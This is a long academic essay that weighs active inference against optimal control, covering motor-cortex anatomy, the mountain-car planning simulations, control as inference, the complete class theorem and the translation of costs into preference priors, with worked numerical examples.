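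This is decent evidence, and the theory explains some puzzling facts. It is less impressive as a test, because anatomists had already noticed the resemblance and Adams and colleagues set out to explain it. They also had some freedom in judging the match, since the motor cortex has little or no layer 4 and the rules about where connections end had to be adapted. Experiments on brain slices have found that forward and backward connections between neighbouring sensory areas can be equally driving and equally modulatory. Adams and colleagues discount this finding because they say slices behave differently from living brains. They may well be right, but the finding weakens the standard against which they measure the motor system.

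The argument also relies on a rather narrow idea of a command. According to Adams and colleagues, a command to one group of muscle fibres should not depend on the commands to others, whereas a prediction must depend on the whole posture. But Todorov and Jordan's controller computes each command from an estimate of the body's current state, so its commands depend on posture too. Optimal control also does not require the last stage of the computation to happen in the cortex rather than the spinal cord.

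Perhaps the most suggestive finding in the review is Michael Graziano's. When he electrically stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys for half a second at a time, the arm moved to a particular location wherever it had started, even though different starting points require different contractions. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the method is controversial because the stimulation is unnatural and can take over all of the motor cortex's output. If the result holds in normal movement, the descending signal specifies where the arm should end up, and something further down determines the contractions.

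A defender of commands could accept this and call the signal a high-level command. *Embodied skillful performance* rejects the idea that skilled movement consists of carrying out instructions in the brain, and argues that active inference removes the motivation for it. That seems too strong, because a prediction that the body's wiring is bound to fulfil functions as an instruction. An experiment can, however, settle where the nervous system converts the signal into muscle activity, and Friston's proposal makes a definite claim about that.

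### Weak reflexes and missing sensors

The idea that the brain specifies a result and lets reflexes produce it is older than active inference, and an early version failed. In the mid-twentieth century, the physiologist Patrick Merton proposed that the brain sets a desired muscle length by adjusting the stretch sensors, and the stretch reflex then contracts the muscle to match. Later experiments showed that the brain activates the sensors and the muscle together, whereas Merton's account required the sensors to be activated first. They also showed that the reflex is too weak to hold a muscle near the desired length against a substantial load.

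Active inference can handle the timing, because its descending signals go to the muscle and the sensors at once. The weakness of the reflex is a harder problem. Suppose the reflex in the one-joint arm produces a force equal to $\mu - s$, and gravity pulls the arm back with a force of 0.2. With both precisions at 1, the arm comes to rest at 0.6, where the two forces balance. A reflex ten times as strong would get it to 0.96. The agent with the weak reflex could reach 1 by expecting to be at 1.4, but it would then be sending a false "prediction" for the sake of its effects, which is hard to distinguish from a command.

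The rule for action given earlier avoids the problem because action keeps building up for as long as any error remains. A simple stretch reflex, however, contracts the muscle roughly in proportion to the stretch. A better defence is that the agent also predicts force, which sensors in the tendons measure. It could then expect both to be at 1 and to feel a pull of 0.2. Its generative model must then include the weight of the arm and anything it holds, which is some of the knowledge that the inverse model had to contain.

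People who have lost proprioception provide a more direct test, since they have no proprioceptive signal to compare with the predictions. *Manual Motor Performance in a Deafferented Man* (Rothwell et al., 1982) describes a man whose nerve disease had removed the feeling from his hands but left his strength almost intact. With his eyes closed, he could draw figures in the air and move his thumb accurately through different distances. In fast movements, his muscles fired in the normal sequence. Yet his hands were nearly useless in daily life, and he couldn't write with a pen, fasten his buttons or hold a cup in one hand.

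How badly this damages the theory depends on how the spinal circuit is wired, and Adams and colleagues sketch several possibilities. In one, the descending signal excites the motor neurons and signals from the muscle inhibit them. Without the muscle signals, the full prediction would drive the muscle, so the man could move, but the descending signal would be acting as an ordinary command. In another, the muscle signals excite the motor neurons and the descending signal inhibits them. Losing the muscle signals should then leave little to drive the muscle, which does not fit what the man could do. The conventional scheme explains his case more easily. His forward model still gets a copy of each command, so for a while he can estimate where his thumb is, but the estimate drifts because nothing corrects it.

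Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, accepts the core commitments of predictive processing, the wider view that the brain works by minimising prediction error, but raises a series of problems for active inference as its account of action and offers a replacement. In the one-joint reach, the agent moves only because its false expectation has already produced an error of 0.5, which the movement then removes. On Vance's alternative, as his title indicates, action keeps errors from arising. The agent must therefore act before there is an error to drive it, so it needs another way to find the right action. It seems to need an inverse model for this, which would lose some of the simplicity that made Friston's proposal attractive.

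### Agents that do not know what they did

Friston's agent keeps no copy of its motor commands (an efference copy), so it has to infer its own movements from its senses, as it infers everything else, which seems like a needless handicap. Defenders of active inference reply that most of the evidence for efference copies shows only that the brain predicts the sensory effects of movement, which is also part of their theory.

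*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) measures the handicap in simulation. Its agents choose among plans rather than control muscles, but the simulation does isolate the effect of the handicap. Action-aware agents remember what they have done, while action-unaware agents must use the positions they observe to infer which plan they have probably been following, then decide whether to continue it. Neither kind knows at the start what its actions do.

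In the first experiment, ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents each had 100 attempts at finding a goal in a T-shaped maze, with 64 possible plans of three actions. All the action-aware agents failed for the first six attempts, and from attempt 33 they succeeded almost every time. The action-unaware agents all succeeded from attempt 36, with a few more mistakes overall. The second experiment used a grid of nine squares, 256 plans and 180 attempts. All the agents were reaching the goal by about attempt 38, but then both groups got worse, and on some attempts fewer than half succeeded. The drops were larger for the action-unaware agents. Both groups recovered, and their success rates mostly stayed above 60 per cent. In both groups, some poor plans became more probable than the best ones because of their expected free energy, so the decline seems to come more from how plans are scored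 than from the missing record of actions.

In the mazes, an agent without a record of its actions could usually infer its last move, because it could see exactly which square it was on and each action had a fixed effect. Bodily movement is harder to infer because muscles are noisy and their feedback arrives late. Even in the mazes, the missing record added a lot of computation, because an action-unaware agent has to reconstruct its past separately for every plan it might have been following. With 256 plans and four past positions, it makes about a thousand belief updates, compared with four for an action-aware agent. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* concludes that this currently prevents such agents from scaling to larger problems. It also notes that the action-aware design, which it describes as close to bringing back the efference copy, has become the most common way to simulate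 active inference in discrete tasks.

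## The case for expectations in place of costs: planning

In the one-joint reach, the agent always moves to shrink the gap between what it senses and what it believes. This works for an arm with nothing in its way, but it fails when a car at the bottom of a valley has an engine too weak to climb straight to a parking place on the hillside. The car has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed, and an agent that only tried to shrink the present gap would drive at the hill and stall. The agent needs a way to work out that moving away now serves the goal later, which the value function provides in optimal control.

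Friston, Samothrakis and Montague (2012), in *Active inference and agency*, proposed two schemes for planning that use prior beliefs in place of costs. Friston and colleagues summarised both three months later in *What is value*. In the "agency-free" scheme, the agent has no representation of its own actions and expects to move from state to state as an optimally controlled agent would. In the "agency-based" scheme, the agent expects to end up in a particular state and infers the actions that will take it there.

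### Expecting the optimal transitions

The agency-free scheme starts from the optimal policy $\pi$ of an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent's prior copies the transitions that this policy produces:

$$P(x_{t+1}|x_t) = T\big(x_{t+1}\,|\,x_t,\pi(x_t)\big)$$

The left side no longer mentions actions. To choose one, the agent uses a second table, $R(o|o_t,a)$, the probability that its next observation will be $o$ given its present observation and action $a$. It picks

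$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_o R(o|o_t,a)\,E_{Q(x_{t+1})}\big[\ln P(o|x_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $Q(x_{t+1})$ is the agent's belief about the next state, found by applying the prior transitions to its belief about the current state. Under this formula, the agent favours actions that lead to observations it already expects.

Somebody must solve the control problem before writing this prior. In the three-hour heating problem, the agent should be certain that a warm room will stay warm during the first hour, because the optimal policy heats it. For the second hour, it should give this a probability of 0.7, because the policy then leaves the heater off. These probabilities come from Bellman's recursion and the costs of 3 and 1, so whoever wrote the prior used the costs, even though the agent never does. Friston and colleagues say that active inference can implement any optimal policy but "does not solve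 the optimal control problem explicitly".

They also say that the agent's actions are "exactly the same" as those of the optimal policy. That claim needs a qualification. Suppose the agent is sure that the room is warm and its thermometer is right 80 per cent of the time. In the first hour, running the heater scores −0.50 in the formula and leaving it off scores −0.75, so the agent heats the room, as the policy would. In the second hour, heating scores −0.75 and leaving the heater off scores −0.85, so the agent heats the room again, whereas the policy would not. A warm reading is still the more likely one, and heating increases its probability, but a prior over temperatures can't include the cost of heating. Attaching every cost to a state wouldn't solve the problem, because if the optimal policy takes a gamble that usually fails, the agent expects to fail and will prefer an action that makes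 failure certain.

One fix is to let the agent sense its own actions. If it can feel whether the heater is running, its prior can make a running heater surprising in the second hour, so the agent will leave it off. This fits the account of movement, in which the agent senses what its muscles are doing. But the equivalence then holds only when each action has its own recognisable sensation or a nearly certain result.

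Like any stored rule, the copied policy stays the same when somebody insulates the room. Because $\pi$ takes the state as known, an agent that is unsure of the state averages what the policy would do in each possible state. Its prior gives it no reason to check a second thermometer before acting. So the scheme is mainly useful for showing that a modeller can restate a policy as a belief.

### Expecting only the destination

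The agency-free scheme puts the solution of the control problem into the prior. The agency-based scheme puts in only the problem and leaves the agent to solve it. If $N$ is the last step and $k$ the present one, the generative model is

$$P(o,x,u) = P(x_N)\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(x_{t-1}|x_t,u_t)\,P(u_t)\prod_{t=0}^{k}P(o_t|x_t)$$

The new variables $u_t$ are control states, which represent the agent's own actions within its model. The transitions run backwards in time, from each state to the one before it. Friston and colleagues explain that they encode "where I came from, not where I am going", and that this form is convenient because it lets the modeller state the goal directly as a prior on the final state. The model has four components:

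| Component | What it contains | Value in the mountain-car simulation |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | Every state has its own observation |
| $B_1, B_2, \dots$ | For each control, the probability of each earlier state given the later one | The equations of motion run backwards, slightly blurred |
| $c$ | The probability of each final state | At the parking place with zero velocity |
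| $d$ | The probability of each control | Equal for all five controls |

A one-hour heating problem shows how the agent infers an action. Let $c$ make it certain that the room ends up warm, and let $d$ give "heater on" and "heater off" equal probability. An unheated cold room never warms up, so a room that is warm after an hour without heating must have started warm. If warm and cold starts are equally likely and the heater was on, a room that ends up warm started warm with probability 0.56 and cold with probability 0.44. An agent that starts in a cold room therefore infers with certainty that the heater will be on, because only heating can explain the change from cold to warm.

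An agent that starts in a warm room gives "heater off" a probability of 0.64, although heating is the surer way to keep the room warm. This is a side effect of the backward transitions, under which "heater off" explains a warm start better than "heater on" does, by 1 to 0.56. This belief doesn't determine what the agent does, because control states are not actions. As before, the agent chooses the action most likely to produce the observation it expects next. It expects a warm reading, so it runs the heater, even though it believes it is probably leaving the heater off. Friston and colleagues say that a control state may or may not correspond to anything the agent is really doing.

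With more than one step, the agent has to infer the intermediate states and the controls together. Let the vector $\alpha_t$ hold its probabilities for the states at step $t$, and let $\beta_{t,j}$ be its probability for control $j$ between steps $t-1$ and $t$. It updates them in turn:

$$\alpha_t \propto \exp\Big(\ln A^{\top}o_t + \sum_j \beta_{t+1,j}\,\ln B_j\,\alpha_{t+1} + \sum_j \beta_{t,j}\,\ln B_j^{\top}\alpha_{t-1}\Big)$$

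$$\beta_{t,j} \propto \exp\big(\alpha_{t-1}^{\top}\ln B_j\,\alpha_t + \ln d_j\big)$$

The first term in the update for $\alpha_t$ is the evidence from the observation at that step, which is absent for future steps. The second term raises the probability of states from which the agent could reach the state it expects next, and the third raises the probability of states it could reach from the previous one. The update for $\beta_{t,j}$ raises the probability of a control that would connect the two neighbouring states, weighted by the control's prior probability.

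At each moment, the agent works backward from the second-to-last time step to the next one, and repeats this sweep until its beliefs settle. Information about the goal spreads backward from the end while information about the present spreads forward, until the two meet and form a path. The agent then acts, takes in the new observation and starts again. Friston and colleagues speculate that the brain might do something similar in nested rhythms, with cycles of about 25 milliseconds for the sweeps and about 250 milliseconds for steps in real time.

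The method is fast because it treats the agent's beliefs about different moments as independent of one another, which is an approximation. With five controls and 16 steps there are about 153 billion possible plans, and the agent never lists them. (Bellman's recursion doesn't list them either.)

Unlike the agency-free scheme, this one keeps the main advantage of a cost function. When somebody insulates the room, the modeller or a learning process changes the $B$ tables, and the agent infers a new path to the same goal. But a prior on the final state can express less than the original costs did. The heating problem has a cost for every cold hour, whereas a prior on finishing in a warm room doesn't cover the temperature before then. To include it, the modeller would have to add priors for the earlier hours.

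### Parking the car

Friston and colleagues tested the agency-based scheme on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise with a car in a valley. They divided position and velocity into 32 bins each, giving 1,024 states, and divided time into 2-second steps. The agent could apply five levels of force, from strong leftward to strong rightward. Its control prior was uniform, so it had no preference for weaker forces. It began at rest at position 0, and its goal was to be at position 1 with zero velocity after 16 steps. It repeated its updates eight times before each action.

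The car first moved away from the goal, gained momentum on the opposite slope and then reached the parking place. The agent had anticipated nearly this path from the beginning and revised it little. It was sometimes unsure which control was in force, but it always selected the action that matched the most probable control. It therefore found a roundabout route without a value function, using a prior that described only the end of the trip.

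The simulation is a narrower test than Friston and colleagues describe. Each state has its own observation, so the agent always knows which bin it is in, although they introduce the example as control with partially observed states. This weakens their claim that an active inference agent needs to know only the sensory consequences of its actions, because here those consequences are the same as the effects on hidden states. The agent also received correct equations of motion instead of learning them, and the simulation includes no optimal controller for comparison.

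Van de Laar and de Vries (2019), a separate group, got a similar result with a different model in *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing*. Their car's engine has a maximum force of 0.04, while the hill pushes back with up to 0.05 on the way to the goal. The agent's transitions run forwards, its actions are its inferred controls, and its goal is a prior on what it will observe. This prior is vague for the first 19 steps and then requires the car to be parked. The agent backed up to the left, then drove right at full throttle and reached the goal. A comparison car that drove right at full throttle from the start never got over the steep part. This is a very weak baseline, but the result suggests that the 2012 simulation's success didn't depend on backward transitions or on a separate rule for choosing actions.

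Both mountain-car agents had accurate models of how the car moves. In another simulation, van de Laar and de Vries gave an agent a badly wrong model of its senses. The agent moved along a line leading away from a heat source and expected to feel a temperature of 4. The true temperature at position $z$ was $100/(z^2+1)$, but the agent modeled it as $-z$. It still settled where the temperature was 4. It looked only two steps ahead and kept correcting itself with new readings, so it only needed to know that the temperature fell as it moved away. A wrong model would do more harm in the mountain-car task, because an agent has no reason to back away from its goal until it can predict how much speed it will gain by doing so.

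### What "without cost functions" means

The August 2012 paper is titled "Active inference and agency: optimal control without cost functions". In *What is value*, Friston and colleagues describe a more modest aim. They want to "accommodate optimal control within the larger framework of active inference", and say they are not proposing an alternative implementation of it. Even the abstract of *Active inference and agency* says that cost functions are "absorbed into prior beliefs", which is very different from doing without them.

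According to Friston and colleagues, the model's vectors $c$ and $d$ specify "the goal and prior costs on control", and the prior on the final state takes the place of a terminal cost function. They relate replacing costs with priors to the complete class theorem, under which different pairs of beliefs and costs can produce the same decisions.

The title accurately describes what the agent computes with. Neither scheme adds up costs over time or stores a cost-to-go, and the agency-based agent finds its path by the same kind of updating it uses to estimate where it is. The agency-free scheme saves the designer no work. In the agency-based scheme, the designer doesn't have to supply the solution but still has to specify where the agent should end up and which controls it should favour. An engineer would have to specify about as much to set up the same parking task with a terminal cost.

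### Counting on luck

Researchers still build agency-based agents. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes a 2025 design in which a higher level of the model supplies priors on both the initial state and the desired final state. The agent infers a sequence of actions leading from one to the other and revises it as observations arrive.

A known flaw of inferring actions from a goal is that the agent can become too optimistic. In the one-hour heating problem, the agent that starts in a cold room assumes it will reach its goal, so it infers both that it will run the heater and that the heater will work, although heating fails to warm a cold room one time in five. This does no harm here, because heating is the best action anyway, but it matters when one option is riskier than another.

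In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) write preference priors as exponentiated rewards, so that a state with reward $r$ gets a probability proportional to $e^r$. Suppose one option brings a reward of 1 for certain, while another brings 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The first option has twice the expected reward. But inference weights each option by its average value of $e^r$, which is about 2.7 for the first and 15.7 for the second. If the options start out equally probable, the agent then gives the second a probability of 0.85.

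Nuijten and colleagues conclude that inference with goal priors is not yet planning, because it lets the agent settle on lucky outcomes that its policy can't bring about. They adopt a correction from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which adds the agent's uncertainty about its own actions to the free energy:

$$\sum_{t} H\big[q(u_t|x_{t-1})\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, so the term penalises an agent for leaving its choice of action open. If the control prior is uniform and the agent's predictions must also follow its model of the dynamics, the quantity left to minimise is negative expected reward plus constants. The agent in the example would then take the certain reward. In three grid-world tasks, a planner with this correction and further terms that reward information-gathering did better than versions that lacked either. The 2012 car did not need the correction, probably because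 its motion was so predictable that its plans could rely little on lucky outcomes.

Value functions have also returned to active inference. When an agent scores whole plans, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. To avoid this, Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, have their agent learn a successor matrix, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state later, given its current state. Multiplying those expected visits by how much the agent prefers each state, then adding up the results, gives one number for every starting state. Together, these numbers are a value function. Rangarajan and Rao demonstrate the method on the mountain car, among other tasks.

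## The objection that a preferred expectation is a cost under another name

Rangarajan and Rao could build a value function from preferences because a preference prior assigns a number to every outcome. Critics of active inference argue that this number is a cost, and support the claim with a short formula.

### Translating a cost into an expectation

Let $c(o)$ be the cost of outcome $o$. The matching preference prior is

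$$P^*(o) = \frac{e^{-c(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{o} e^{-c(o)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives the cost back:

$$c(o) = -\ln P^*(o) - \ln Z$$

The cost of an outcome is therefore its surprise under the preference prior minus $\ln Z$, which is the same for every outcome. For costs of 0, 1 and 3, $Z$ is 1.418 and $\ln Z$ is 0.349.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
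|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Preferred probability | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Surprise | 0.349 | 1.349 | 3.349 |

Suppose one action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability, and another leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.8 and outcome 3 with probability 0.2. Their expected costs are 0.5 and 0.6, and their expected surprises are 0.849 and 0.949. An agent that minimises expected cost and one that minimises expected surprise both choose the first action, and by the same margin. They also agree about any other pair of actions, because an action's expected surprise is always its expected cost plus 0.349.

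Writers who favour active inference accept the formula. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025), which reviews how active inference relates to older theories of choice, defines an outcome's utility as the logarithm of its preferred probability.

The translation between preferences and costs has some limits. An outcome with a preferred probability of zero has an infinite cost. An agent that doesn't care where it is on an endless line has a valid cost function, zero everywhere, but no preference prior, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. Modellers can avoid this problem by bounding the line. A more serious limit is that the translation requires the agent to score actions by expected surprise alone. Many versions of active inference add a term for the spread of the predicted outcomes, which can break the equivalence.

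In the one-joint reach, free energy turned into a quadratic cost on the distance from the target once the belief had settled. For any pair of precisions, that cost is

$$F(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(s-1)^2, \qquad k=\frac{\pi_s\pi_p}{\pi_s+\pi_p}$$

Here $s$ is the sensed position, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_p$ are the precisions of the senses and the expectation. With both precisions at 1, $k$ is 0.5, and with the vaguer expectation it is 0.2. These values match the two starting speeds because the joint's speed equals the slope of this cost. An engineer could write down the cost, have the joint move downhill on it, and get the same movement from a device that never believes it is halfway to the target.

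The engineer would find it odd, though, that $k$ combines the precision of the expectation, which sets how much the target matters, with the precision of the senses, which measures how good the sensors are. Lowering either precision from 1 to 0.25 gives the same $k$ of 0.2. A control engineer would normally leave the sensors out of the cost and deal with their noise when estimating the state.

### Control as inference

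Control as inference comes from engineering and machine learning, where researchers use the algorithms of statistical inference to find good actions. The usual method adds a variable $R$ to the model, which is 1 if things go well and 0 otherwise. (Many authors call it the optimality variable.) Its probability depends on the cost:

$$P(R=1|o) = e^{-c(o)}$$

An outcome that costs nothing is certain to count as a success, one that costs 1 counts with probability 0.368, and one that costs 3 with probability 0.050. The agent then supposes that it has succeeded and uses Bayes' rule to infer what it probably did:

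$$P(a|R=1) \propto P(a)\sum_o P(o|a)\,e^{-c(o)}$$

An agent that draws a goal from the preference prior and plans for it picks the goal for its desirability, without regard to whether it can reach it, as Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*. Suppose, with the same three outcomes, that one action leads to the best outcome one time in a hundred and otherwise to the worst, while another always leads to the middle one. The agent aims for the best or the worst outcome 74 per cent of the time, and then takes the first action, because only that action can produce either. An agent that supposes success weighs each outcome's desirability by its chance of happening. If the two actions start out equally probable, it gives the first a probability of only 0.14.

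Unlike control as inference, active inference has no success variable and puts preferences into the generative model itself. Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues worked out how the two approaches are related in *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020). Other writers have treated the extra variable as an important difference between them. Imohiosen and colleagues disagree, calling the variable "merely a generalization" that lets a modeller use any cost function, including one that doesn't come from a natural distribution over observations.

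The arithmetic supports the objection for at least one version of active inference, in which the modeller multiplies the agent's predictions by its preferred distribution and then infers the action. For the two earlier actions, with expected costs of 0.5 and 0.6, multiplying by preferred probabilities gives weights of 0.482 and 0.571, while supposing success gives 0.684 and 0.810. The two sets of weights differ only by the factor $Z$, so both methods give the second action a probability of 0.54. Gottwald and Braun conclude that this version is a special case of control as inference in which the reward is $\ln P^*(o)$.

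Both methods slightly favour the action with the higher expected cost because they give too much weight to lucky outcomes, the bias that Nuijten and colleagues set out to correct. So although the formula turns costs into probabilities exactly, an agent that conditions on those probabilities may choose differently from one that minimises expected cost.

One difference remains, because control as inference can attach a cost to states and actions as well as to observations. Imohiosen and colleagues remove it by defining the cost on observations, as active inference usually does. Their combined model uses a Gaussian distribution over what the agent observes at each time step, to represent both the reliability of the sensor and the importance of the goal. For past steps, the variance of this distribution is the measurement noise, and for future steps, its precision (the inverse of the variance)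 is the weight that the cost puts on missing the target.

Their only experiment is a small simulation of a linear system with two state variables and one control. For the first 50 steps, the controls are random and the algorithm only estimates the state. It then switches to control, and its actions match those of a linear quadratic regulator. This confirms the algebra for an easy case with little noise, but it doesn't test the harder part of the claim, because the agent observes both state variables and the control itself. Nothing is hidden from the agent, so controlling what it observes is the same as controlling the world. Including the control among the observations also lets the preferences penalize effort, which a prior over room temperatures could not do in the heating problem.

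### Deriving active inference from costs

Two other groups started from optimal control and arrived at active inference. In van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2021), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, the designer begins with an ordinary cost for each time step, adds up the costs over the planning period, and defines the agent's goal prior as

$$\tilde p = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big)$$

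where $\Gamma$ normalises the distribution and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. If the costs are quadratic, the prior is Gaussian and the weights in the cost become precisions, multiplied by $\lambda$. Putting this prior into the free energy gives

$$F = E_q\Big[\ln\frac{q}{p}\Big] + \lambda\,E_q\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] + \ln\Gamma$$

Here $p$ is the agent's model of the system without any goals, and $q$ is its belief. The first term penalises beliefs that depart from the model, the second is $\lambda$ times the expected cost that an engineer would minimise, and the last is a constant.

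The cost is clearly part of the free energy but not all of it, so van de Laar and colleagues present their result as conditional. They identify when minimising free energy solves the original control problem, and prove that linear-quadratic-Gaussian control is a special case. Their scheme still needs a cost function, which the designer writes and then exponentiates.

*Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) starts from a mismatch between active inference and the free-energy principle behind it. The principle is about keeping average surprise low over an unlimited time, yet most applications to control add up surprise over a fixed number of steps or discount the later ones. Control theory has a well-developed treatment of the unlimited case, which compares policies by their average cost per hour because their total costs are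 all infinite. In the heating problem, heating all the time is the better policy because its long-run average cost is 1 per hour, compared with about 1.09 for heating only when the room is cold.

They give the agent a separate distribution $R$ for how things should go, which they call the reference model, in addition to its generative model of how things do go. They then "designate as cost functions" two kinds of surprise, one under each model. The first is

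$$J(s_t) = -\ln R(s_t)$$

which, they say, "can represent any control objective". The agent has to keep the average of both surprises low, along with the gap between its beliefs and its generative model. To find out how, they use a version of the Bellman equation in which the cost at each step is the amount by which that step's total exceeds the long-run average. What the equation adds up is no longer a cost-to-go but a "surprise-to-go". The best behaviour follows by taking the transitions that the generative model considers feasible and giving each a weight of $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the surprise-to-go of the state it leads to.

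This derivation is awkward for anyone who wants active inference to replace optimal control, because it brings back the Bellman equation along with the cost. But it is also useful to proponents of active inference, because it lets Sennesh and colleagues describe reflexes, movement and decisions with a single objective whose target may change over time, whereas many recent models have fixed preferences. They also cite evidence from neuroscience and ecology that animals maximise reward minus cost per unit of time in many decisions, which is the quantity an average-cost theory needs.

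### The complete class theorem

Friston and colleagues cite the complete class theorem in support of replacing cost functions with prior beliefs, but their critics argue that the theorem makes this replacement always possible and therefore uninformative.

The theorem concerns an agent that doesn't know the state of the world, $\theta$, but receives an observation that depends on it. A decision rule $\delta$ maps each observation to an action. The cost function is given, so every rule has an expected cost $r(\theta,\delta)$ in each state. A rule is Bayes for a prior $\pi$ if it minimises the average

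$$\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, r(\theta,\delta)$$

*Bayes with No Shame (2026)* gives the modern form of the theorem, in which every admissible rule is either Bayes for some prior or a limit of such rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does better in some state without doing worse in another. The theorem requires technical conditions, such as a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of states. Abraham Wald proved the first such results in the mid-twentieth century, and according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), he had to assume a strong form of continuity for the costs. *On Experiments* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior. But if a prior gives some states no probability, a rule's performance in those states doesn't affect whether it is Bayes for that prior, so a Bayes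 rule can still be inadmissible.

For example, suppose the cost is 3 for leaving a cold room unheated, 1 for heating a warm room, and 0 otherwise. The thermometer is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Expected cost if the room is cold | Expected cost if the room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 0 | 1 |
| Never heat | 3 | 0 |
| Heat when the reading is cold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Heat when the reading is warm | 2.4 | 0.8 |

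The last rule is inadmissible because following the thermometer is better in both states. Each of the other rules is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Following the thermometer is best when the prior probability of a cold room is between about 0.08 and 0.57.

The range of priors for which following the thermometer is best shifts with the costs, so an observer of the heating agent could not separate its beliefs from its costs. If leaving a cold room unheated costs 30 instead of 3, that range is from about 0.01 to 0.12.

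Beliefs and costs are interchangeable here because the average cost depends only on their product. One agent might give a cold room a probability of 0.5 and assign three times as much cost to a mistake made when the room is cold as to the other mistake. It would rank every rule in the same order as an agent that gives a cold room a probability of 0.75 and assigns both mistakes the same cost. The second agent's prior accounts for the difference in cost, much as Friston and colleagues say priors can.

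But active inference needs to exchange costs for probabilities in the opposite direction. Absorbing the cost of a cold room into the prior raised the probability of a cold room from 0.5 to 0.75, whereas a preference prior would make a cold room improbable. The theorem's prior is about a state that the agent cannot change, so an agent that minds the cold should prepare for it, while a preference prior is about outcomes that the agent can bring about. The theorem therefore shows that beliefs and costs can replace each other in explaining a choice, but the exponential formula provides the translation that active inference needs.

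The theorem can't show that costs are dispensable either. It takes the cost function as given and finds only the prior, and without a cost function we could not say which rules are admissible. It also doesn't help a critic show that there is a cost inside the agent, since a stored table of actions can be an admissible rule. Advocates of active inference have used the theorem to argue that any neural network that minimises a cost can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. That may well be a helpful way for an observer to analyse a network, but it doesn't show what is inside the network.

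### Translation in both directions

If a preferred expectation can be rewritten as a cost, then a cost can also be rewritten as a preferred expectation, and nothing in the formula makes the cost more fundamental. This is a good reply to critics who conclude that active inference is merely optimal control in disguise.

Gottwald and Braun call one version of active inference a special case of control as inference, while Sweeney and colleagues call control as inference a special case of active inference. The claims are compatible because they are about different versions of active inference. Gottwald and Braun mean the version that multiplies predictions by preferences, which amounts to control as inference with one particular reward. Sweeney and colleagues mean the current version, which scores actions by expected free energy and so also includes the value of information about hidden states.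 Leaving out the extra terms and writing the preferences as exponentiated costs gives control as inference. Sweeney and colleagues conclude that the theories they review are "not formally identical" but have "strong structural correspondences".

Wherever the translation between costs and expectations is exact, the two theories predict the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour can favour expectations over costs. The case for expectations must therefore rest on other grounds, such as the anatomy of the motor system, the ease of the computation, or something that probabilities contain and costs do not.

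Preferred probabilities do depend on the scale of the costs. If an engineer doubles every cost in the first example, to 0, 2 and 6, the first action is still best, but the preferred probabilities go from 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 to 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, which describe a much pickier agent. (Adding 5 to every cost leaves the probabilities unchanged because $Z$ absorbs the change.) An agent that only ranks actions by expected surprise will behave the same after the doubling, but the scale matters for most active inference agents because they do more than that.

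Such agents often choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. In the formula Sweeney and colleagues give, if the agent has no habits that favour one action over another, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$, where $G$ is the action's score and $\gamma$ is a precision. When $\gamma$ is 1 and the score is expected surprise, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.525 under the original costs and 0.550 under the doubled costs.

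The scale also determines how much the agent will give up for information. Surprise and information gain are both measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, so an agent can add them directly. Suppose the second action would also bring 0.15 nats of information about a hidden state. Under the original costs it is worse than the first by 0.1, so the information makes it the better choice, but under the doubled costs it is worse by 0.2, which is more than the information makes up for. A cost function defined only up to a change of units doesn't determine this choice until someone specifies how many units of cost a nat is worth.

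This is an advantage in clarity, since a modeller who writes down a preference distribution has already answered the question, but somebody still has to choose the answer. Researchers who start from a cost need an extra number to turn it into a distribution. Van de Laar and colleagues call this number $\lambda$, and Sweeney and colleagues call it $\gamma$ and compare it to an exchange rate between utility and information. Imohiosen and colleagues call theirs the "key unknown" in the translation and have the algorithm estimate it.

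Nor do theories of utility have to leave the scale open. Gottwald and Braun describe a family of models in which an agent maximises its expected utility minus a charge for the thinking needed to depart from its default behaviour:

$$E_p[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the agent's default distribution over its options, $p$ is the distribution it ends up with, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving from $p_0$ to $p$. The agent's limited capacity for processing information determines $\beta$, so a researcher can in principle test the model by giving people less time to decide. Gottwald and Braun contrast this with rewriting a given distribution as $e^{-\beta E}$. They point out that anyone can rewrite any positive function this way, but that doing so doesn't explain why the quantities $E$ and $\beta$ should exist.

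Gottwald and Braun make a similar point against loose talk of utility. Economists usually require a person's choices to satisfy strict consistency conditions before they say the person has a utility function, so that claim can be false. But if utility is just the logarithm of some probability, it can fit any behaviour. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that both frameworks may be languages for describing behaviour more than theories that explain it. This seems right about the frameworks in general, but particular models within them, such as Todorov and Jordan's account of reaching, make predictions that can fail.

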